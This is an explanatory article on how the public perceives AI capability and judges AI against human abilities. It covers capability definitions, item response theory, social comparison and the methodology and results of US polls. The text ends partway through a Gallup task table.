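# Public perception of AI capability, and how people judge AI against their own abilities

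## What people are judging when they judge an AI system

Public perception of AI capability is what people believe artificial intelligence systems can do and how well. Psychologists, pollsters and computer scientists all study it. These beliefs have practical consequences whether or not they are true. According to the In-Mind article *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, people who overestimate a chatbot's understanding may rely on it too heavily for legal or mental-health advice, while people who are too sceptical may ignore useful feedback from a language-learning app.

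Much of the argument about AI today concerns large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a huge body of text and uses them to produce new text; programmers don't write out the rules it follows. Two people can use the same model and reach opposite opinions of it. One plausible explanation is that people judge the model against their own skill, so it impresses people it outperforms and disappoints more skilled ones. This may be partly right, but people can also disagree about AI for other reasons, and we need a few definitions to tell those reasons apart.

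### What a system did and what it can do

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) adopts a philosophical definition by Harding and Sharadin, in which a system has the capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". A system "tries" when its output is best understood as aimed at the task, whether or not it has intentions. Perceived capability is how well a person believes an AI system can do a task, rather than how well it does it.

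The word "reliably" rules out lucky successes. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, adds that success must not be a coincidence, which excludes a system that has memorised the answers or found a way to game the test. Cognitive scientists have long distinguished performance, which is what someone does on one occasion, from competence, which is the underlying capacity. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate the distinction with a student who passes by cheating without knowing the material and another who knows it but fails because of anxiety.

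An AI system can fail a test despite having the ability being tested, as an anxious student might. Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers forget this, though most people who follow AI have heard the warning that a system can pass without the ability, like a student who cheats. In one case they describe, Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. Lampinen then noticed that the human participants had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the task. Once Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the human participants had faced. The same model can also fail a problem when it must answer at once but solve it when it may write out more intermediate steps.

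A determined enthusiast can use this defence to excuse any failure. Lewis and Mitchell found that language models got worse at letter puzzles (ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?) when the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool, and that counting is not analogy. This distinction may matter to a theorist of cognition, but someone who needs the puzzle solved has little reason to care why the model failed.

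Outside the laboratory, people judge a system from a few examples of its work and seldom notice the conditions that produced them. Carro and colleagues list what an evaluator should report because it can change the result: the model's name and version, the exact prompt, any tools the system may use, its computing budget, and how much its answers vary across repeats of the same test. Two users who both say they tried "ChatGPT" may differ on every item in that list.

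### Ability and difficulty

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It covers far more tasks than a casual user would try, but the score still only measures performance on those tasks. Burden's *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that a system scoring 80% is probably better than one scoring 50%, but the percentages do not show how capable either system is, because the meaning of a score depends on how hard the tasks were.

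Item response theory deals with this by giving ability and difficulty separate numbers on a common scale. Psychologists built it for human examinations, and AI researchers now borrow it; *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026), for instance, applies it to language models that mark short exam answers. In the simplest version, the chance of success depends only on the ability *a* of whoever attempts the task minus the difficulty *d* of the task:

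P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d)))

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) defines a task's difficulty as the ability level at which a system has a 50% chance of solving it. A system with ability 1 solves a task of difficulty 0 about 73% of the time and a task of difficulty 2 about 27% of the time. More flexible versions of this approach add a number for how sharply a task separates strong systems from weak ones.

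Suppose one person asks this system a single question of difficulty 0 and another asks it a single question of difficulty 2. The chance that the system succeeds on the easy question and fails on the hard one is 0.73 × 0.73, or about 53%. More often than not, then, the two people have opposite experiences of the same system, and both report them accurately. To infer the system's ability from its answer, each would need to know how difficult the question was for a machine. People usually have to guess, and one way they do so is human projection, the expectation that what is easy for people is also easy for AI.

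The formula also simplifies by giving each system a single ability. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that "ability" in such models describes performance within one benchmark and one way of running it, not general intelligence. Researchers who measure several abilities at once find an uneven profile. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), the AI systems mostly shared the same strengths and weaknesses. They scored well on factual memory, language and social understanding, and poorly on planning actions and on object permanence, the knowledge that a thing persists when it is out of sight. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) described this unevenness as "jagged", noting that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions and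 still struggle to count the objects in a picture. A single score for "how good AI is" therefore depends on which tasks are chosen, and people who use AI for different work will choose different tasks.

### The verdict and its yardstick

Even a perfect estimate of a system's ability is not yet an opinion of whether the system is any good. For that, a person needs something to compare it with. One can write the verdict as a subtraction:

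V = A − Y

Here A is the ability that a person perceives in the AI system, and Y is the yardstick they compare it to. A positive V means that the system looks impressive, and a negative V means that it falls short. Four yardsticks are common: the average person, a specialist, oneself, and error-free performance. In formal evaluations the yardstick is called a baseline, and Carro and colleagues treat it as a separate element of the evaluation. In conversation people mostly leave it out, so "It's good at law" could mean that the system is better at law than my neighbour or that it could replace my solicitor.

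In an invented example, translation skill is scored from 0 to 100 (a scale separate from the *a* and *d* above). An AI system scores 80, a professional translator 90, and a beginner 40. Both people have tested the system thoroughly and rate it at 80. If each judges it against their own skill, the translator's verdict is 80 − 90 = −10 and the beginner's is 80 − 40 = +40. The translator calls the system not quite good enough and the beginner calls it remarkable, although they agree on its skill level.

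The same system looks different again against other standards. Suppose that the average person, with some half-remembered school French, translates at level 30.

| Yardstick | Level | Verdict on a system at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| The average person | 30 | +50 |
| Oneself (the beginner) | 40 | +40 |
| A specialist | 90 | −10 |
| Error-free performance | 100 | −20 |

When two people disagree about a system, the cause may lie in any part of the subtraction. One of them may be wrong about the AI. If the translator had seen only one botched contract and put the system at 60, her verdict would drop from −10 to −30, and more testing would correct it. Or one of them may be wrong about themselves. A beginner who believes he translates at 70 arrives at +10 instead of +40, and testing the AI won't help because the error is in Y. Such errors are well documented. Noba's *Social Comparison*, a textbook chapter,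 reports a study by Dunning and colleagues in which the lowest-scoring quarter of students placed themselves above the middle of their class. Finally, both may have all the levels right but use different yardsticks. If the beginner asks whether he could send the system's work to a publisher, instead of whether it beats him, his verdict falls from +40 to −10 because he has changed the question, not because he has corrected a mistake.

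The verdict alone does not reveal which of these is at work. The translator's −10 could mean that she compares the system with herself or with specialists in general, because she is a specialist and the two yardsticks have the same value. Mistakes can also cancel out. A beginner who overrates both himself and the system by 20 points still arrives at +40, the verdict he would have reached had he judged both correctly. To find out whether people judge AI by their own abilities, a researcher has to measure the system's perceived ability, the self-estimate and the yardstick separately, or fix the yardstick in the question, as a YouGov poll did by asking respondents to compare AI with named people.

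Some opinions of an AI system do not depend on the gap between its ability and a person's own. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a system which reaches a human level by a non-human route lacks real competence. Raising the system's score from 80 to 95 would not change the mind of someone who reasons this way, because they object to the method. Millière and Rathkopf reply that the test should be whether the method generalises. An unfamiliar procedure that works for any pair of numbers counts as competence at addition, while a giant table of memorised sums does not. They accept human abilities as a starting point for studying language models, but not as a condition that any competence must meet.

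### Social comparison

Psychologists have long studied how people compare themselves with others. In 1954 Leon Festinger proposed that people have a drive to evaluate their own opinions and abilities, and that they do so in large part by looking at others, a process he called social comparison. A runner who times herself learns little about her ability until she knows other runners' times. Festinger stressed accuracy as the motive, since people who misjudge their abilities may suffer for it. Later psychologists added the wish to feel good about oneself. The review article *Social Comparison*, in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, covers both motives by defining social comparison as comparing oneself with others in order to evaluate or enhance some aspect of the self.

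Applied to AI, the two motives lead to different predictions. A translator who wants to judge accurately should revise her view of the system, herself or both when a system beats her. If she mainly wants to feel good about her skill, she has reason to treat the system's errors as revealing and its successes as trivial, which lowers A. She also has reason to think a little better of her own work, which raises Y, and either change makes her verdict on the system harsher.

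Research on how people compare themselves with each other only partly supports the less flattering picture. *A social comparison theory meta-analysis 60+ years on* (Gerber, Wheeler and Suls, 2018) pooled six decades of studies. When people were not under threat and could choose, they strongly preferred to compare themselves with someone better rather than someone worse. Even under threat, comparing themselves with someone worse was not the dominant choice. Yet people usually rated themselves lower after seeing someone better and higher after seeing someone worse, an effect called contrast, which was largest for estimates of ability. People's views of their own ability are therefore not a fixed standard for judging AI. Using a strong system may lower a person's opinion of their own skill, which would make the system look even better.

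All of this assumes that people compare themselves with machines, which Festinger's theory does not guarantee. As Noba explains, the skill has to matter to the person, and the other party has to be similar enough. A casual tennis player measures herself against other casual players rather than professionals, and few people feel slow because a car is faster. Whether people see a chatbot as similar enough is an empirical question. The marketing researcher Jacob Teeny leans towards yes in Kellogg Insight's *Knock Knock. Who’s There?* (2025). Teeny argues that because generative AI talks much as a person does, people treat it as "a kind of semi-human" and compare their abilities with it as they would with another person. If that is right, the comparison should be stronger with systems that converse than with software that runs in the background.

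### Opinion and reliance

What people think of a system is separate from whether they use its advice, and researchers have two terms for how people treat that advice. Algorithm aversion is reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better than the alternative. Algorithm appreciation is giving advice more weight when told it comes from an algorithm rather than a person.

Neither term describes a verdict in the sense of V = A − Y. A doctor may rate a diagnostic program above herself and still overrule it because she is the one who will answer for the result. Heavy reliance by itself doesn't amount to appreciation either. In an experiment reported in In-Mind, people made numerical estimates, saw advice from ChatGPT, and then gave that advice more weight than their own first guess, whereas people in older studies of advice tended to favour their own judgement. But this experiment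 compares ChatGPT's advice with people's own judgement. To show appreciation, an experimenter has to present the same advice as coming from a human and find that people give it less weight.

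## How surveys measure public attitudes to AI

Most claims about what the public thinks of AI rest on opinion polls. These polls usually ask about something other than AI's abilities, such as whether people feel worried or how often they use a chatbot, but news stories often treat a poor result as evidence that people have a low opinion of what AI can do. The conclusions a poll can support depend on who answered, how the pollster worded the question, and what respondents took "AI" to mean.

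### Who answers

In a probability panel, the pollster invites people chosen at random, and nobody can volunteer. The Pew Research Center, a research organisation in Washington, runs its American Trends Panel this way. According to the methodology of its report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, Pew posts letters to a random sample of home addresses and selects the adult in each household whose birthday comes next, which prevents the person keenest to take part from volunteering. Most members answer online, and a few answer by telephone. The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, uses a similar panel called AmeriSpeak.

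YouGov, a commercial polling company, runs an opt-in panel whose members sign up themselves and earn money for answering. It uses "sample matching" to make its respondents resemble the country. For *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a poll from March 2024, YouGov drew a random sample from a large government survey and chose panel members who matched the people in it. The respondents may still differ from those people in ways that nobody recorded. This is a concern for polls about AI because people who fill in online surveys for money may be more comfortable with technology than their neighbours.

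Probability panels have a milder form of the same problem, because most people decline the invitation to join. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports that 86% of the members sampled for a June 2026 survey answered (3,488 of 4,069), but the rate falls to 3% once Pew counts everyone who refused to join or later dropped out. For a July poll, AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) reports that 24.9% of households joined the panel and 29.7% of invited members completed the poll, which multiply to an overall rate of 7.4%.

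Pollsters use weighting to correct for some of the differences between their respondents and the population. If people under 30 make up 20% of adults but only 10% of respondents, each young respondent counts double. AP-NORC weights by age, gender, region, race, education and vote in the 2024 election. Weighting by age corrects the mix of ages, but the results will still be biased if young people who answer polls like AI more than young people who don't answer them.

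Weighting also makes the result less precise. The usual margin of error, at 95% confidence, is

margin = 1.96 × √(D × p(1 − p) / n)

where *p* is the share giving an answer, *n* is the number of respondents, and *D* is the design effect, the factor by which weighting and other features of the sample increase the variance. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from the University of Pennsylvania, had 1,320 respondents and a design effect of 1.67. For an answer near 50%, that gives a margin of about 3.5 points, where a simple random sample of the same size would give 2.7. In effect the survey was as precise as a simple random sample of 790 people. The margin covers only the luck of the draw, so neither refusals nor badly worded questions show up in it.

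Results from the two kinds of panel differ little on the speed of AI development. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, carried out in late September and published in October. YouGov (2026) and Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) contain similar results.

| Pollster | Panel | When (2026) | Too quickly | About the right pace | Too slowly |
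|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | Probability | February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | Opt-in | May–June | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC | Probability | September | 64% | About 25% | 8% |

The polls agree less on party differences than on the overall figure. AP-NORC found a 22-point gap between Democrats (76% "too quickly") and Republicans (54%), while YouGov found a 5-point gap. Opinion may have shifted over the summer, the panels may differ, or the results may differ partly by chance, since margins of error are much wider for subgroups than for the full sample. YouGov's own overall figure had been 71% three weeks earlier, on what the company calls a similar question, and the difference between its two figures is bigger than any between the three pollsters.

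### What the questions ask

Pew asks about AI more regularly than most, and its questions are typical of the field.

| Subject | What Pew asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | How much have you heard or read about AI? | 48% "a lot" (February 2026) |
| Feeling | Does its growing use in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% more concerned (June 2026) |
| Jobs | Will it lead to more or fewer jobs over 20 years? | 71% fewer (June 2026) |
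| Trust | Will you ever trust it to make important decisions for you? | 13% yes (June 2025) |
| Use | Do you ever use an AI chatbot? | 49% yes (February 2026) |

None of these questions measures perceived capability. The trust question comes closest, but people may answer no because they think AI will never be good enough or because they think humans should make important decisions. Pew's questions about AI's proper role have the same ambiguity. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025), 66% said AI should play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love. Presumably some of them doubt that AI could judge this, while others would object even if it were always right.

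Among people in the same Pew survey who had heard of AI, 22% thought it had "been made a bigger deal than it really is", 38% thought it had been made a smaller deal, and 38% thought the descriptions were about right. These answers don't clearly show whether people think AI's abilities are overrated, because "big deal" could just as easily refer to its danger or expense.

Few surveys ask people directly how capable AI is. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked how much of the time people can trust the information that AI generates, which is at least partly a question about accuracy, and YouGov has asked whether AI reasons better or worse than humans. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that her team keeps its questions broad and free of jargon because many respondents rarely think about AI. A good question about capability would have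 to name a task, a system and a standard of comparison, which would make it hard to answer for someone who has never used a chatbot.

Results also depend on which answers a survey offers. Pew often includes "not sure", and Yam said that a third of adults chose it when Pew asked whether AI would benefit or harm them personally. When asked about the pace of AI, 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure. AP-NORC's three published answers add up to about 97%, so only about 3% could have been recorded as unsure.

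Offering a middle answer has an even larger effect. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys with different wording. Many respondents chose a middle position when they could, and the positive share fell to 9% in both Pew's and Gallup's surveys. In Gallup (2026), 52% said that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. All five surveys had more negative answers than positive ones. A report can therefore safely say that more Americans are negative than positive about AI, but the 9% figure is low in large part because respondents had a middle option.

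Changing two or three words can alter what a survey question measures. In 2024 Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and 33% of adults said they had. In 2026 it asked whether they ever use one, and 49% said yes. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would count in the 2024 figure but probably not in the 2026 one, so continuing use has probably grown by more than the 16-point difference.

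### What people take "AI" to mean

Until 2025, Pew gave respondents a one-sentence definition of AI before asking how much they had heard about it. Pew told them that AI "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do" and gave "recognizing speech or pictures" as examples. In February 2026, Pew dropped the definition and asked, "How much have you heard or read about artificial intelligence (AI)?"

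Pew's old definition of AI fits dictation software better than a chatbot that drafts contracts. Quinnipiac's definition describes a more powerful technology that can create text and images and make decisions. It is hard to say which way Pew's wording swayed respondents, because the mention of speech recognition sounds harmless but "tasks that humans typically do" may remind people of their jobs.

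The share of Pew's respondents who had heard "a lot" about AI rose by seven points a year, from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025. Under the new wording, which gave no definition of AI, it was 48%. Either awareness had stopped rising or the new wording hid a further rise, perhaps because the examples in the old definition had reminded people of AI they already knew. Annenberg's figures suggest a plateau, at least from early 2026, since 45% had heard a great deal or a lot in February and March and 43% in June and July. They can't show what happened in the second half of 2025. Pew could have settled this with a split-sample experiment, giving a random half of its respondents the old definition and the other half none.

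The change also affects the question about concern and excitement, though less visibly. That question's wording has stayed the same since 2022. But in 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023), it came straight after the awareness question, as it did again in 2025, so respondents had just read the definition. The published questionnaire in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) opens with the concern question and contains no definition. Strictly speaking, people who answered in June 2026 therefore did so under different conditions from respondents in 2023 and 2025.

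When a survey doesn't define AI, respondents rely on their own idea of it. In February 2026 Pew asked an open question about the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), and generative AI and language models (6%). Fewer than 0.5% named AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) lists *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* among the films that people mentioned. Two respondents can therefore both tick "more concerned than excited" when one is picturing a homicidal robot and the other ChatGPT.

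### A trend and a single reading

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports Pew's results on concern and excitement about AI from November 2021 to June 2026.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% |
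| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% |

Almost the whole increase in concern shown in the table came between December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and August 2023, when concern reached 52%. The wording did not change between those two surveys, so it can't explain the jump. The overall share hardly moved over the next three years, even though AI systems improved enormously, so the latest systems can't fully explain the level of concern in 2026. The 2021 figure is less comparable because Pew then asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", but it is within a point of the 2022 figure.

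Small changes deserve less attention because they could be chance. The rise from 50% to 52%, for example, is within the 2.4-point margin of error for the difference between the two surveys. For two separate samples, that margin is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, which were 1.6 points in 2025 and 1.8 in 2026.

Although the total stayed flat, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64 between 2023 and 2026. The latest rise among the younger group came when the survey dropped the definition, but the change in wording is unlikely to be the main cause, because their concern had also risen by eight points the year before, when the definition was still included.

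Pollsters can measure change more precisely by surveying the same people twice. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of its respondents in both early and mid-2026. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose by about 12 points between the two surveys. Comparing each sample as a whole gave a 95% confidence interval of 6.9 to 16.6 points for the rise, while tracking how each person's answers changed narrowed it to 9.0 to 16.1 points.

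The repeat interviews also showed that people hold some of these opinions loosely. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the United States only fell from 42% to 39%, but the correlation between individuals' answers in the two surveys was 0.64. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone had kept their relative position. The correlations for the other three questions that Annenberg checked were between 0.55 and 0.66. The data-centre result suggests that some respondents had changed their minds, while others may have given a slightly different answer to a question they had never thought much about.

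### Attitude scales

Psychologists reduce this kind of noise by asking many related questions and averaging the answers. One widely used example is the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale, which Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway published in 2020. People rate their agreement with 20 statements from 1 to 5. Twelve statements, including "Artificial Intelligence is exciting" and "I am impressed by what Artificial Intelligence can do", form a positive subscale. The other eight, including "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister" and "I think artificially intelligent systems make many errors", form a negative one. Schepman and Rodway score the two subscales separately because a person can be both hopeful and afraid.

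To check that the items in a subscale belong together, researchers usually calculate Cronbach's alpha. When the items vary equally, it is

α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

where *k* is the number of items and *r* is the average correlation between them. Schepman and Rodway reported 0.88 for the positive subscale and 0.83 for the negative one, which psychologists consider good. But alpha goes up with the number of items even if they are no more closely related. With an average correlation of 0.35, four items give an alpha of 0.68 and twelve give 0.87. A high value shows that people answer the items consistently. It doesn't show what the items measure, or that a person would give the same answers next month, which takes a repeat test like Annenberg's.

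The division into two subscales is also open to question, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and this alone can make positive and negative items look like separate attitudes. The first study was small, with about a hundred participants in Britain, although Schepman and Rodway later found the same two-part structure in a sample of around 300.

The scale's main weakness for studying perceived capability is that it mixes capability with approval. Agreeing that "Artificially intelligent systems can perform better than humans" counts towards a positive attitude, so someone who fears AI because it is so capable scores higher on the positive subscale. Schepman and Rodway also asked participants how comfortable they felt with particular uses of AI and how capable they thought AI was at each. Comfort strongly predicted scores on the scale, while perceived capability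 was a weaker predictor. A high score is therefore better evidence that people are comfortable with AI than that they think it is capable.

### Experts and the public

The most quoted comparison between experts and the public appears in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the field. It reports that 73% of AI experts expect AI to have a positive impact on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of American adults. The figures come from Pew, which surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October of that year.

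No list of AI experts exists from which to draw a random sample, so Pew collected the names of authors and speakers at 21 conferences held in 2023 and 2024. These included technical meetings such as NeurIPS, business events such as the AI in Finance Summit, and conferences on ethics and fairness. Pew emailed 7,933 people living in the United States. Few replied at first, and Pew eventually offered a $25 gift card. About 13% of those on the list were included in the results, which Pew left unweighted and describes as representing only the experts who responded. Yam added that these people work in or study the field, and agreed with her interviewer that someone who expected AI to do harm might not have stayed in it.

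Better sampling might narrow the 50-point gap between experts and the public, but is unlikely to remove it. The gap is about AI's consequences rather than its ability. Pew asked how AI would affect the way people do their jobs over the next 20 years. An expert and a cashier could agree on what AI will be able to do and still disagree about whether it will make the cashier's work better. They could also feel differently about AI while agreeing on its ability. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 51% of the public and 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited. A positive effect on how people do their jobs also doesn't mean that nobody will lose one. Among the experts, 39% expected fewer jobs overall, so some of them must have expected both a positive effect and job losses.

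The AI Index also covers a survey of beliefs about AI's future ability, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and members of the public to predict specific developments. On questions about capability, the public's forecasts matched the experts' in only 9% of cases, and where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. The experts' forecast of AI's accuracy in 2030 on a set of very hard mathematics problems was 25 percentage points higher than the public's. But the public gave AI a better chance than the experts did of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical questions that each carried a million-dollar reward. The public is more worried about AI than experts are but generally expects less of it, so a poll on concern is a poor measure of how capable people think AI is.

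According to the report's list of highlights, experts expect generative AI to assist with 80% of American working hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%. In the main text, the experts' median is 18% and the gap is about 8 points, so the 80% is almost certainly a mistake.

### Surveys outside the United States

Americans are more pessimistic about AI than people in most other countries. In spring 2025 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries. According to the AI Index, 59% agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said that such products make them nervous. These figures add up to 111%, so at least 11% of respondents must have agreed with both statements. On Pew's question, these people would have had to choose a side or take the middle answer, whereas Ipsos asked about each statement separately. It is therefore risky to compare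 an American figure from Pew with a foreign one from Ipsos and attribute the difference to national character.

Comparing countries within one survey is safer, but the samples may still differ from country to country. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries. More than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. The Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than the country's population. The researchers found that the differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education, but that adjustment can't show how people who are not online would have answered. The AI Index also includes data on whole populations, which show that AI use rises with a country's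 income per head. Office workers in Lagos may well use AI more than those in Lyon, even if Nigerians as a whole use it less than the French.

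## What the public says when asked to compare AI with people

Between 16 and 20 July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 American adults whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. 33% said better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same; the other 13% presumably weren't sure. YouGov then repeated the question with other people in place of the average person, from a toddler to the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. Since only the person changes between questions, the answers show how much people's judgment of AI depends on whom they compare it with.

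### A lead of four points

AI's lead over the average person is four points, and YouGov's stated margin of error is also about four points, so it is tempting to conclude that the lead is just about real. But the stated margin applies to a single percentage. The gap between two percentages is less certain, because a respondent who says "better" instead of "worse" raises one share and lowers the other. For two answers to the same question, the 95% margin on the gap is

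margin = 1.96 × √([p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²] / n)

With p₁ = 0.33, p₂ = 0.29 and n = 1,110, the formula gives a margin of error of 4.6 points, but it leaves out the design effect. YouGov's stated margin of 4.0 points is 1.36 times the 2.9 points that a simple random sample of that size would give, and scaling the 4.6 by the same factor gives 6.3. AI's true lead over the average person could therefore be anything from about −2 to +10 points, so the poll can't show which opinion is more common.

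| AI compared with | AI thinks better | AI thinks worse | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average toddler | – | – | +45 |
| Average elementary school student | – | – | +40 |
| Joe Biden | 51% | 17% | +34 |
| Donald Trump | 52% | 19% | +33 |
| Average high school student | – | – | +27 |
| JD Vance | 43% | 19% | +24 |
| Kamala Harris | 45% | 22% | +23 |
| Republicans | – | – | +15 |
| Democrats | – | – | +13 |
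| Barack Obama | 37% | 27% | +10 |
| Average person | 33% | 29% | +4 |
| Average computer programmer | – | – | +2 |
| Average college professor | 30% | 29% | +1 |
| Neil deGrasse Tyson | 23% | 27% | −4 |

The margin of error is close to six points for every row that gives both shares. Tyson was the only named person to come out ahead of AI, and his result could be a tie. AI's leads over the politicians are too large to be due to chance.

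### Rating the human

Replacing the average person with a professor changed the answers surprisingly little. If people think professors reason better than the average person, the change should only move answers against AI. The "better" share fell by three points and the "worse" share stayed the same, so hardly anyone seems to place AI between the two. Americans may have a low opinion of professors, but it is more likely that many respondents were answering a simpler question about machines. Someone who believes that a computer can't think at all will rank it below everybody, and someone amazed by ChatGPT may rank it above everybody, without either giving much thought to professors.

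Naming politicians did change people's answers, but this reveals little about AI. Trump and Biden both fell between the average high school student and the average elementary school student. Respondents are unlikely to have meant this as a serious estimate of how either man reasons, and some were probably using the question to insult a politician they dislike.

The party breakdown supports this. Republicans use AI more than Democrats do and expect more good from it, and for most of the figures they were also more likely to say that AI thinks better. But for Trump, Vance and Elon Musk, Democrats were more likely to say so. If the parties differed only in their opinion of AI, Republicans would favour it more in every comparison, so the reversal has to come from Y in V = A − Y, the respondent's opinion of the human. This fits an earlier YouGov poll about the IQs of political figures, in which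 Democrats and Republicans generally gave higher scores to their own side.

However, Trump, Biden and Harris ranked below AI even among supporters of their own parties. More Republicans put AI above Trump than below him, and the same was true of every other figure on the list except Musk. Among Democrats, the exceptions were Obama, Tyson and Bill Gates.

The answers about ordinary party members don't fit with the answer about the average person. AI led Democrats by 13 points and Republicans by 15, but the average person by only 4. YouGov weighted its sample to be 31% Democratic and 33% Republican, so for the three results to agree, the remaining 36% of Americans would have to lead AI by roughly 14 points. Leads don't have to average this way, but it is doubtful that people rate independents so highly. YouGov's explanation is that people mark down the other party's intelligence more than they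 mark up their own party's. Opponents therefore lower each party's rating, but not the average person's.

### AI compared with "you"

YouGov's list of 14 individuals included "you", so respondents also compared AI's thinking with their own. More said that AI thinks better than said it thinks worse. YouGov's article on the poll doesn't give the percentages, and with a margin of error of about six points, a small lead could easily be chance. Still, people tend to flatter themselves in surveys, so one might have expected most of them to put themselves ahead.

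An earlier survey gives a clearer figure, but only for people who used large language models. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) at Elon University surveyed 500 American users and found that 49% considered the models smarter than themselves. About half of American adults used such models at the time, so that is roughly a quarter of all adults, not counting any non-users who would have agreed.

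In the same survey, only 39% said that the model they mainly used showed an ability to think and reason at least some of the time. At least one user in ten must therefore have called the models smarter than themselves without saying that the one they mainly used could think and reason. For these people, "smarter" probably meant something like "knows more". This is a reason to be careful with YouGov's results too, since a person might call a chatbot smarter because it has more general knowledge, yet deny that it thinks better.

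Neither survey shows that people compare AI with themselves unprompted, because respondents will make whatever comparison a question asks for. A better test would use each respondent's individual answers, since national totals can't show how one person's answers differ between questions. If people have a stable opinion of AI and compare it with themselves, those who think they reason better than the average person should rate AI lower against "you" than against the average person.

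### Facts, reasoning and creativity

YouGov also asked how AI compares with humans at three kinds of question.

| Questions that require | AI better | AI worse | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 44% | 18% | +26 |
| Complex reasoning | 33% | 28% | +5 |
| Creativity | 25% | 37% | −12 |

AI's lead on facts and its deficit on creativity are well outside the margin of error, while complex reasoning is another tie. Asking about separate parts of "thinking" therefore brings out opinions that don't show up in answers to the general question. People who said they use AI a lot were more likely to put it ahead on all three. They may have learned from experience what it can do, or they may use it a lot because they already thought well of it. A single poll can't show which.

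The public's view of AI's factual knowledge fits what researchers have measured, since AI systems did well on factual memory in the study of cognitive profiles described earlier. It is also compatible with a March 2026 poll in which only 21% of Americans thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, and 27% said hardly ever (Quinnipiac University, 2026). YouGov asked for a comparison with humans, who also get facts wrong, but Quinnipiac didn't mention humans, so its respondents may well have been comparing AI with error-free performance. A chatbot that is right nine times out of ten could beat most people at a quiz and still be a poor source for someone who can't tell which answer is wrong.

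Creativity can't be checked against an answer key the way factual questions can. A story's score depends on who is judging it and what they value, so it isn't possible to say whether the 25% or the 37% are right.

### Everyday tasks, 2023 and 2026

Questions about particular tasks are less vague than questions about "thinking", and Gallup has asked them with Bentley University. Gallup (2023) surveyed 5,458 adults about nine tasks. It asked how well AI does each one "compared with a person", according to EMARKETER's *Humans are better than AI at performing these key tasks*. Gallup (2026) interviewed 3,270 adults between 4 and 11 May 2026.

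In the first survey, people rated AI highest at tasks that websites had long given to algorithms. Tech Brew (2023) reported that 38% thought AI was better than a person at customising what people see online, 27% at recommending products and 26% at helping with homework. People rated AI lowest at hiring, driving and medical advice. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports how much opinion had changed three years later. The 2026 levels below are the 2023 figures adjusted by those changes, so they could be off by a point because of rounding.

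| Task | AI worse than a person, 2023 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending whom to hire | 69% | About 69% | Almost none |
| Driving a car | 68% | 61% | −7 |
| Giving medical advice | 62% | 57% | −5 |

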